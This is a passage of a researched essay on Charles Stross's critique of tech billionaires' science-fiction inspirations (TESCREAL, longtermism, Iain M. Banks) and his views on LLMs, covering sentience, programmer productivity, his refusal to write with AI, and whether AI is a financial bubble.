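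Stross was hardest on longtermism, which he described as the belief that harm to living people matters little if it helps humanity to colonise the universe. In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, the literary scholars Boucher and McAvan trace this worry to Nick Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold 10⁵⁸ digital lives. About 10¹⁰ people are alive today, or one for every 10⁴⁸ of those future lives.

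Boucher and McAvan call the implications genocidal. That follows only for someone who counts possible people equally with living ones and accepts no limits on what may be done to increase the total, and a longtermist can accept such limits. Stross is also unfair to effective altruism when he writes in the essay that it discounts the relief of present suffering, since many of its supporters give money to prevent malaria.

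A more serious problem is that the label covers people who want opposite things. Ozy Brennan asks in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* whether the label is informative at all, and the writer R. U. Sirius, a longtime associate of transhumanists, asked Torres in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* whether many people really believe the whole bundle. Boucher and McAvan themselves list Ray Kurzweil, who looks forward to the singularity, under the same heading as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns against it. Andreessen wants AI companies left alone, while many effective altruists want governments to restrain them, and a shared ideology cannot explain such disagreements.

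Gebru and Torres could reply that both sides believe superhuman AI is possible and will decide humanity's future, and that this belief attracts money and talent whether people are hopeful or afraid. That one belief, rather than seven ideologies, would then explain the race.

### The AFP interview

The news agency AFP interviewed Stross in 2025, twenty years after *Accelerando*, when Musk was close to the Trump administration. Stross said he had been trying in the novel to "bottle up all the future shock" of his years as an overworked programmer on the edge of a nervous breakdown. He remembered the members of the Extropians' mailing list as "some interesting and very odd people".

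He also believed that Kurzweil had "strip-mined" the list's conversations for his books predicting the singularity. This may be partly true, but Kurzweil had already published a book of forecasts about intelligent machines in 1990, before the list contained much he could have used. Stross drew on the same conversations, and on Kurzweil, for *Accelerando*, but he published it as a novel.

Stross told AFP that TESCREAL is "what you get" when bright, technologically minded former Christians reinvent religion. He described Christianity as a template for religions that combine ideas from many sources, and said that TESCREAL does this with ideas about technology. He had made the comparison by 2017, when he suggested in a talk to hackers in Leipzig that they read the singularity as a story and note each point where "and then a miracle happens" would fit. He traced the story to Nikolai Fyodorov,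 a Russian Orthodox thinker, and his disciple Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who derived the rocket equation.

Others have noticed the likeness to religion. Greg Epstein, who trained as secular humanist clergy, finds digital gods, moral codes and threats of damnation in the technology world's beliefs about AI (Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*). The proposed line of descent is more doubtful. People who hoped to live for ever and reach the stars could easily have developed similar ideas in 1890s Moscow and 1990s California without the Californians having read the Russians. The label "former Christians" does not fit everybody either, since Yudkowsky was raised as an Orthodox Jew.

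Stross told AFP that he was "fleeing screaming from writing about the near future", and that readers also seemed to want something cosy. One of his projects is set in the far future, where humanity's descendants have religions based on TESCREAL. They fight holy wars over who will set the rules in an AI heaven for uploaded minds "that nobody's actually built yet". He got the idea by asking what would happen if there were no singularity but everybody believed in it.

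### Warnings or advertisements?

The economist Noah Smith responded to Stross in Noahpinion's *In defense of science fiction*. He agreed that readers can take a warning as an advertisement, as when fans of *Liar's Poker*, Michael Lewis's exposé of 1980s bond trading, asked Lewis how to get into the business. But Smith found hardly any technologies on Stross's list that fiction had warned against. He argued that novels about Mars and orbital habitats tend to be hopeful, as are many about longer lives and virtual worlds, and that science fiction has friendly robots such as R2-D2 and WALL-E as well as murderous computers.

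Smith is mostly right about this. The best exception is *Snow Crash*, a satire in which private companies have taken over most government work, though even there the Metaverse is one of the more enjoyable places.

Smith then pointed out that Stross's history of the genre supports almost the opposite charge, because if Gernsback and Campbell were promoting capitalism and conquest, billionaires who came away wanting both had understood them correctly. Smith doubted that the books had made them want these things. Science fiction includes Le Guin as well as Heinlein, and Iain M. Banks as well as Vernor Vinge, so anyone who reads widely will find a wide range of politics, and a billionaire who concludes from it that billionaires are good probably wanted to hear that already.

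Banks is a good test of this because many technology leaders admire him. His Culture novels describe a socialist utopia without money, in which enormously intelligent machines called Minds look after everybody. Boucher and McAvan report that Musk has called himself a "utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks" and named his family office after the novel *Excession*. Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his book club in 2015. Bezos calls Banks a favourite, and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, have both cited the Culture as an example of AI going well.

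Walter (2026) observes in *Why Elon Musk can never understand Iain M. Banks* that the Torment Nexus joke does not really fit here, since Banks's Culture is a utopia. He thinks Musk misses something else in the books because of Musk's class. Smith thinks Musk simply took the spaceships from the books and ignored their socialism.

Boucher and McAvan suggest that he may not have had to skip much. The Culture's citizens have little need of politics because the Minds run things, and the Culture's secret service, Special Circumstances, does terrible things for good ends. A man who expects to build such machines and thinks the disruption on the way is worth it can find encouragement in the text without misreading it. Boucher and McAvan conclude that fiction gives technology leaders a ready-made way to picture and justify what they are doing, but they reject the idea that it determines what they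 do. Stross said at the start of the Stuttgart talk that he would examine a similar idea.

The historian Jill Lepore puts more weight on politics. In Kane's August 2026 interview, *Jill Lepore on why Silicon Valley gets science fiction wrong*, she describes an "Artificial State", in which corporate-owned machines govern people who never consented to it. She says science fiction has imagined such a state since the 1860s, nearly always as a nightmare. Her favourite example is E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which people live alone in cells where a machine provides everything, until it breaks down and they die.

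Lepore says the architects of the Artificial State read a lot of science fiction but read it badly. When Kane asked what they get wrong, she said Ted Chiang "had it right" and cited his 2017 essay on runaway capitalism. But in her account, the main influence on the internet's development was libertarianism, and the text she names is a 1996 manifesto, "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace". If she is right about that, the internet might have turned out much the same without the science fiction.

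Eveleth doubted that better reading would help. Musk already names *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* as a favourite, although Eveleth thought he would be a villain in it, and Thiel loves *The Lord of the Rings*, which deals at length with power and corruption. Eveleth thought more harm had come from stories in which clever, bullied boys rise up and take charge because they deserve to. Men who grew up on those stories can still feel like underdogs after becoming some of the most powerful people in the world. Bender found Stross most convincing on inevitability, the idea that science fiction shows the future that must come and that people can choose only how fast to pursue it.

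### What would show influence

Evidence that a book influenced a project should first show that the person read it before forming the plan. Stross says the billionaires are building things from stories they read in their teens, but this cannot be true of Banks's novels in every case. Bezos was 23 when the first Culture novel came out in 1987, and Musk turned 25 the year *Excession* appeared. The orbital habitats that Bezos prefers originated as a serious engineering proposal by the physicist Gerard O'Neill in the 1970s, not in a novel.

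Borrowed names are weak evidence that a book influenced a project, because people name things after books they like. SpaceX named its landing barges after ships in the Culture novels, but it would have needed somewhere to land its rockets even if Musk had never read them. The Metaverse is stronger evidence because Zuckerberg adopted both the word and the general idea. It would be stronger still if his company had made a costly design decision that only made sense as an attempt to copy *Snow Crash*.

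Bezos has a more direct link to science fiction. The Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Neal Stephenson* introduces the author of *Snow Crash* as technically the first employee of Blue Origin, Bezos's space company, where he worked for many years. Records of what Stephenson advised, and of what Bezos did differently as a result, would be better evidence of influence than a list of favourite books.

Public statements are harder to use as evidence. Aeon's *Silicon Valley has a science fiction problem* (2026) recounts that in January 2026 Musk told the US Secretary of War and senior Pentagon leaders at a SpaceX site that "we want to make Star Trek real". He may well have meant it, but the Pentagon is also a SpaceX customer. The speech is good evidence that science fiction helps to sell rockets, but much weaker evidence that it is why he builds them.

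Smith's objection would apply even to a sincere statement, because people choose their own books. One would need to compare the projects backed by founders who read science fiction with those backed by founders who did not but had similar money and opportunities. Smith considered a natural experiment, checking whether values changed where a new censorship code kept certain books from readers, but recognized that governments censor partly in response to the values people already have.

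The clearest borrowing by anyone on Stross's list came from the Italian futurists' manifesto, not a novel. Andreessen quoted it in his own manifesto. Eveleth had already argued in *Wired* that technology leaders resembled the futurists, and some readers had written in to say that this was exaggerated.

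## 2019 to 2026: AI hype and language models

Stross complains that technology billionaires take their plans from novels, but since late 2022 some of them have also been selling a real form of AI, the large language model (LLM). An LLM learns from huge amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known examples. Stross believes that LLMs are not sentient, that their sellers exaggerate what they can do, and that the business is a bubble. He sometimes argues as though these beliefs support one another, but any of them could be true even if the others were false.

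### An airliner without a mind

In December 2019, three years before ChatGPT, Stross gave a talk called "Artificial Intelligence: Threat or Menace?" at a conference on IT at the University of Edinburgh. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a blog post about the talk, reproduces two long passages from it. In one, he returned to his 90/9/1 rule for the near future, which he dates to around 2005. He now suspected that 85% of the world of 2029 was already here, 10% was foreseeable and 5% was unpredictable. In Leipzig two years earlier, he had said 80%, 15% and 5%. The unpredictable share, which had grown fivefold since 2005, alarmed him. These figures are a novelist's impressions, and nobody could check them because there is no way to measure such shares of a world.

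LLMs show how hard the rule is to apply. OpenAI had released GPT-2 earlier in 2019, and it could write a few plausible paragraphs, so the technology was already here. But very few people foresaw what larger versions would do, so most of the technology's effects belong with the surprises.

The other passage is about how Boeing designs airliners. A 787 has around six million parts, and no engineer could design one alone, but Boeing and its suppliers have a process for doing so that doesn't depend on any single person. Stross said that Boeing probably had no mind, although it worked as "an ad-hoc rules-based AI system" and had drives like those of a living thing. This was his usual comparison between companies and slow AIs. It also implies that showing an LLM has no mind does not show how much it can do, since something without a mind may be able to design an airliner, a point Stross has not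 always taken into account.

Stross told Science Fiction Book Club in December 2025 that *Rule 34*, a Scottish police novel he wrote in 2008 and set in 2022, was "a very near-miss at predicting our LLM-riddled present". The AI in the novel is not sentient but takes what he called an alarming role in human relationships. His claim is reasonable, and it matches the "solicitous machines" he had forecast in his 2011 essay on the singularity. But Stross was picking out his own successes, though in the same answer he also mentioned the book's ransomware for 3D printers, which he did not think had happened yet.

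### Data centres and chief executives

Stross wrote about the AI boom several times on his blog in 2025. In *Living in interesting times*, from April, he said the generative AI bubble already seemed to be collapsing. He worried mainly about what would happen to the spare data centres, which he thought the US government could use to identify protesters from face recognition and phone-tracking data.

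The bubble had not burst by September, when Stross described it in more detail in *Interim update*. He wrote that the data centres did not run AI but "at best, deep learning", though computer scientists count deep learning as a branch of AI. He thought the hype was propping up the share prices of the chip maker Nvidia and of OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which had a clear path to profit. OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded, so he must have meant their private valuations. He added that data centres gave property owners a replacement for the offices people had left during the pandemic, and gave power companies a reason to keep old fossil fuel stations running.

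In *The pivot*, from October, Stross expected a crash that would make the crashes of 2000 and 2008 look like "storms in a teacup". He blamed the end of Moore's law, the long run of steady improvement in computer chips. He thought investors were used to better hardware every year and, without it, were putting money into one bubble after another. He compared the AI data centres to Bored Ape NFTs, digital certificates for cartoon apes that briefly sold for very large sums. He accepted that LLMs had limited uses, but thought people would eventually run ready-trained models on their own machines.

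In *Barnum's Law of CEOs*, from December, Stross asked why executives were ordering their staff to use LLMs when "we know that LLMs reduce programmer productivity". He cited a study in which developers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster but worked 19% slower. He also cited a survey of roughly 7,000 professionals in six countries, in which 87% of executives used AI at work, compared with 57% of managers and 27% of employees.

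According to Stross, the people closest to the work make most decisions in a well-run company, and only the disputes that nobody else can settle reach the chief executive. (He credits this to a management book by Gordon Moore of Intel, but he probably means the one by Moore's successor, Andrew Grove.) Chief executives therefore spend a lot of time hearing arguments and ruling on them. LLMs are very good at producing plausible arguments, so Stross thinks chief executives mistake them for intelligence and assume that any employee who avoids them is a slacker or a luddite. Chief executives also make the big purchases, which suits the AI companies.

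Stross calls this a hypothesis. The survey is consistent with it, but also with more ordinary explanations. Executives work mostly with emails, summaries and presentations, which suit LLMs, and they are free to try new software. People whose mistakes show up quickly would provide a better test. If LLMs appeal mainly to those who judge an argument by how it sounds, programmers should be the first to give them up, because code that only seems right fails when they run it.

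### Refusing to write with it

In a post quoted by the blogger Tim Boucher, Stross refused to open a ChatGPT account for two reasons unrelated to the quality of its writing. He expected somebody to hack the user database sooner or later, and he thought that being seen to use ChatGPT was "potential career poison" for a novelist.

Tim Boucher respects Stross but called this attitude stupid. In his view, an alien intelligence has landed on Earth and science fiction writers are refusing to look or listen, though he thinks they are better suited than anyone to question it and perhaps guide it. He fears that if creative and warm-hearted people stay away, the technology will be left to people with doctorates in mathematics who understand less about human needs.

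He assumes that there is an intelligence there to question, which Stross denies. His complaint has more force against Stross's opinions about what LLMs can do than against a decision to write one's own books, because it is hard to judge a tool fairly without using it.

Stross explained that decision in August 2026 in the post "On the non-use of AI in my writing process", which Antipov (2026) summarised for Russian readers in *Скальци и Джордж Мартин объявили войну Майкрософт и Гугл*. Stross writes fiction because he likes the work and sees no point in passing it to an algorithm. He advises other professional authors to avoid LLMs because of where the training text came from and because its owners might make claims against the results. He compares the AI business to trying to sell people their own stolen property. He also complains about the bots that collect text from his blog and sometimes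 overload its old server.

Stross has a personal stake in this because he is among the authors in a $1.5 billion settlement with Anthropic, which had downloaded millions of books from pirate sites to train Claude. The judge had ruled in 2025 that the training itself was fair use and objected to the pirated copies, so the case supports Stross's complaint about how the company got the books, but not the wider view that training on books is theft.

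The warning about career poison has held up well. Antipov also reports the novelist John Scalzi's reaction to the case of a first novel that lost its chance of publication, and possibly of a film, after people suspected its author of using AI. Programs that claim to detect machine-written text are often wrong. An established writer like Stross can answer an accusation by pointing to older books and drafts, but a beginner often has nothing from before ChatGPT to show, and so is in much more danger.

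Stross would accept some help from a model. He describes a program that would put a manuscript's scenes in chronological order, mark where each character appears, and draw a heat map of the names. It would be something like a spell checker, and it would run on his own computer, so no outside company would see the book. He has also made an LLM part of the setting of his new space opera. This partly meets Tim Boucher's demand, since a novelist can examine a technology by writing about it.

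### Sentience

*August 2026 AI links* (2026), an online reading list, reproduces the part of the August post about minds. Stross sees "no reason to credit LLMs with sentience", the capacity to feel or experience anything. He calls them "word-association mechanisms" that have no body and cannot connect the numbers they use for words to anything in the real world.

He then explains why people feel that somebody is there. If there are lion droppings near a watering hole and the gazelles have stopped coming, it is wise to assume that lions are nearby. Evolution favoured ancestors who saw intentions behind such signs, presumably because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed lion. People likewise expect a mind behind any text they read. Joseph Weizenbaum realised this at MIT in the 1960s, after he wrote ELIZA, a very simple chatbot.

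This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that a chatbot has a mind, but it cannot show that the feeling is wrong, because the same instinct is correct when there really is a lion. Stross's case against sentience therefore rests on chatbots' lack of a body, and he is less clear about that argument. Many models now take in pictures and sound as well as text, and engineers have used some to control robots. If contact with the world were enough for feelings, adding a camera would bring a model closer to having them, which Stross would presumably not accept.

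Stross could have drawn a better argument from his 2011 essay, where he wrote that human intelligence grew out of the needs of human bodies. A model with a camera still doesn't get hungry or have any reason to fear a lion. Philosophers disagree about whether feelings require such needs, and there is no agreed test for machine sentience. Stross allows for this uncertainty by saying that he sees no reason to believe that machines are sentient, which leaves the burden of proof with anyone who does. Better performance would not meet that burden, just as building a 787 does not show that Boeing has feelings.

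### Ability

A week before Stross's August post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk posted much the same thing, according to an article excerpted in *August 2026 AI links*. The singularity is supposed to make forecasting impossible, but OpenAI was still signing contracts for data centres years ahead.

The field's vocabulary also encourages exaggeration. A paper in the same list coins the word "glosslighting" for using terms such as "hallucination" and "introspection", which have narrow technical meanings but make a program sound human. A company can benefit from the human associations, then claim only the technical meaning when somebody objects. Stross made a rougher version of this complaint in his remark about deep learning.

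But a product can be both oversold and very good. The economist Brad DeLong, also excerpted there, calls LLMs "autocomplete on steroids", the phrase Stross used in December 2025, and thinks they replay what people once said in similar conversations. DeLong still says their speed makes them powerful.

Stross's most definite claim about what LLMs can do was that they make programmers slower. The study behind it, by the research group METR, followed 16 experienced developers using early 2025 tools on projects they already knew well. The study was careful but too narrow to support his "we know", and the tools improved quickly. In July 2026, Linus Torvalds, who has the final say on what goes into Linux, told contributors that AI was clearly useful. Willison (2026) posted the message, in which Torvalds conceded that this might not have been clear "even just a year ago". Torvalds gave no measurements,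 but he runs a project in which other programmers inspect the code closely. If he is right, the result Stross relied on in December 2025 was already becoming outdated.

Some programmers who like the tools have a complaint close to Stross's. In an August 2026 article excerpted in *August 2026 AI links*, Andrew Stellman describes "vibe slop", the Wall Street Journal's name for output that looks confident and finished but has no substance, which causes problems for people who maintain open source projects. Stellman thinks slop appears when nothing in the process can challenge the output. He therefore writes down what the software must do before a model generates it, has several models review the result because they fail in different ways, and leaves the final judgement to a person.

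Programmers can run their code and test it, and a model can keep trying until the code passes. A business report has no comparable test, so somebody has to notice if the main finding is missing. Stross's idea about plausible text is most useful for explaining such reports, which are also what chief executives receive, and explains much less about programming.

Stross had already given a possible example in April 2025, when he accused the Trump administration of asking ChatGPT how to balance a trade deficit with tariffs and then basing its policy on the wrong answer. If so, the people who accepted the answer were at least as much to blame as the program.

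Stross made his claim about programmers seven months before Torvalds's message. His position had shifted somewhat by the August 2026 post, where he described a job he would like a model to do, though only a small one.

### The bubble

A useful technology can still be a bubble if investors pay more for it than it will ever earn. Stross saw this first-hand in 2000, when the internet survived the dot-com crash but he lost his next job to it. His two comparisons for AI suggest different outcomes. In September 2025 he called it "dot-com 3.0", which suggests a crash followed by decades of use. A month later he compared it to the Bored Ape NFTs, which suggests that very little will be left.

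The apes are the worse comparison because people bought NFTs largely in the hope of selling them for more. Nobody can resell an answer from Claude, so most customers presumably want to use it. Stross could reply that many of these customers are companies whose bosses have fallen for plausible text. If so, those companies should start cancelling once the results disappoint them.

Stross's point that OpenAI and Anthropic had no clear path to profit does not prove that AI is a bubble either, because a young company may spend more than it earns in order to grow. He was clearly wrong about the timing in April 2025, when he thought the collapse had begun. By October he was writing that it was "impending", and in November he still called AI an over-hyped bubble.

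An article in *August 2026 AI links* repeats some signs of a bubble that the technology writers Tim O'Reilly and Mike Loukides suggested in December 2025. They include circular financing, in which suppliers invest in AI companies that then spend the money on the suppliers' products, corporate AI projects that never get past the trial stage, and investors demanding profits that the companies cannot produce. O'Reilly and Loukides also listed signs that would count against Stross, such as AI data centres that stay busy for years. Signs of a recovery after a crash would be strong growth at companies that sell AI applications and customers who can measure what they gain from them. Such a recovery would fit "dot-com 3.0" much better than the apes.

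Stross's prediction about local models is one way a crash could happen even if LLMs are useful. If customers find a model on their own machines good enough, they will stop paying the AI companies, which will still have to pay for the data centres.
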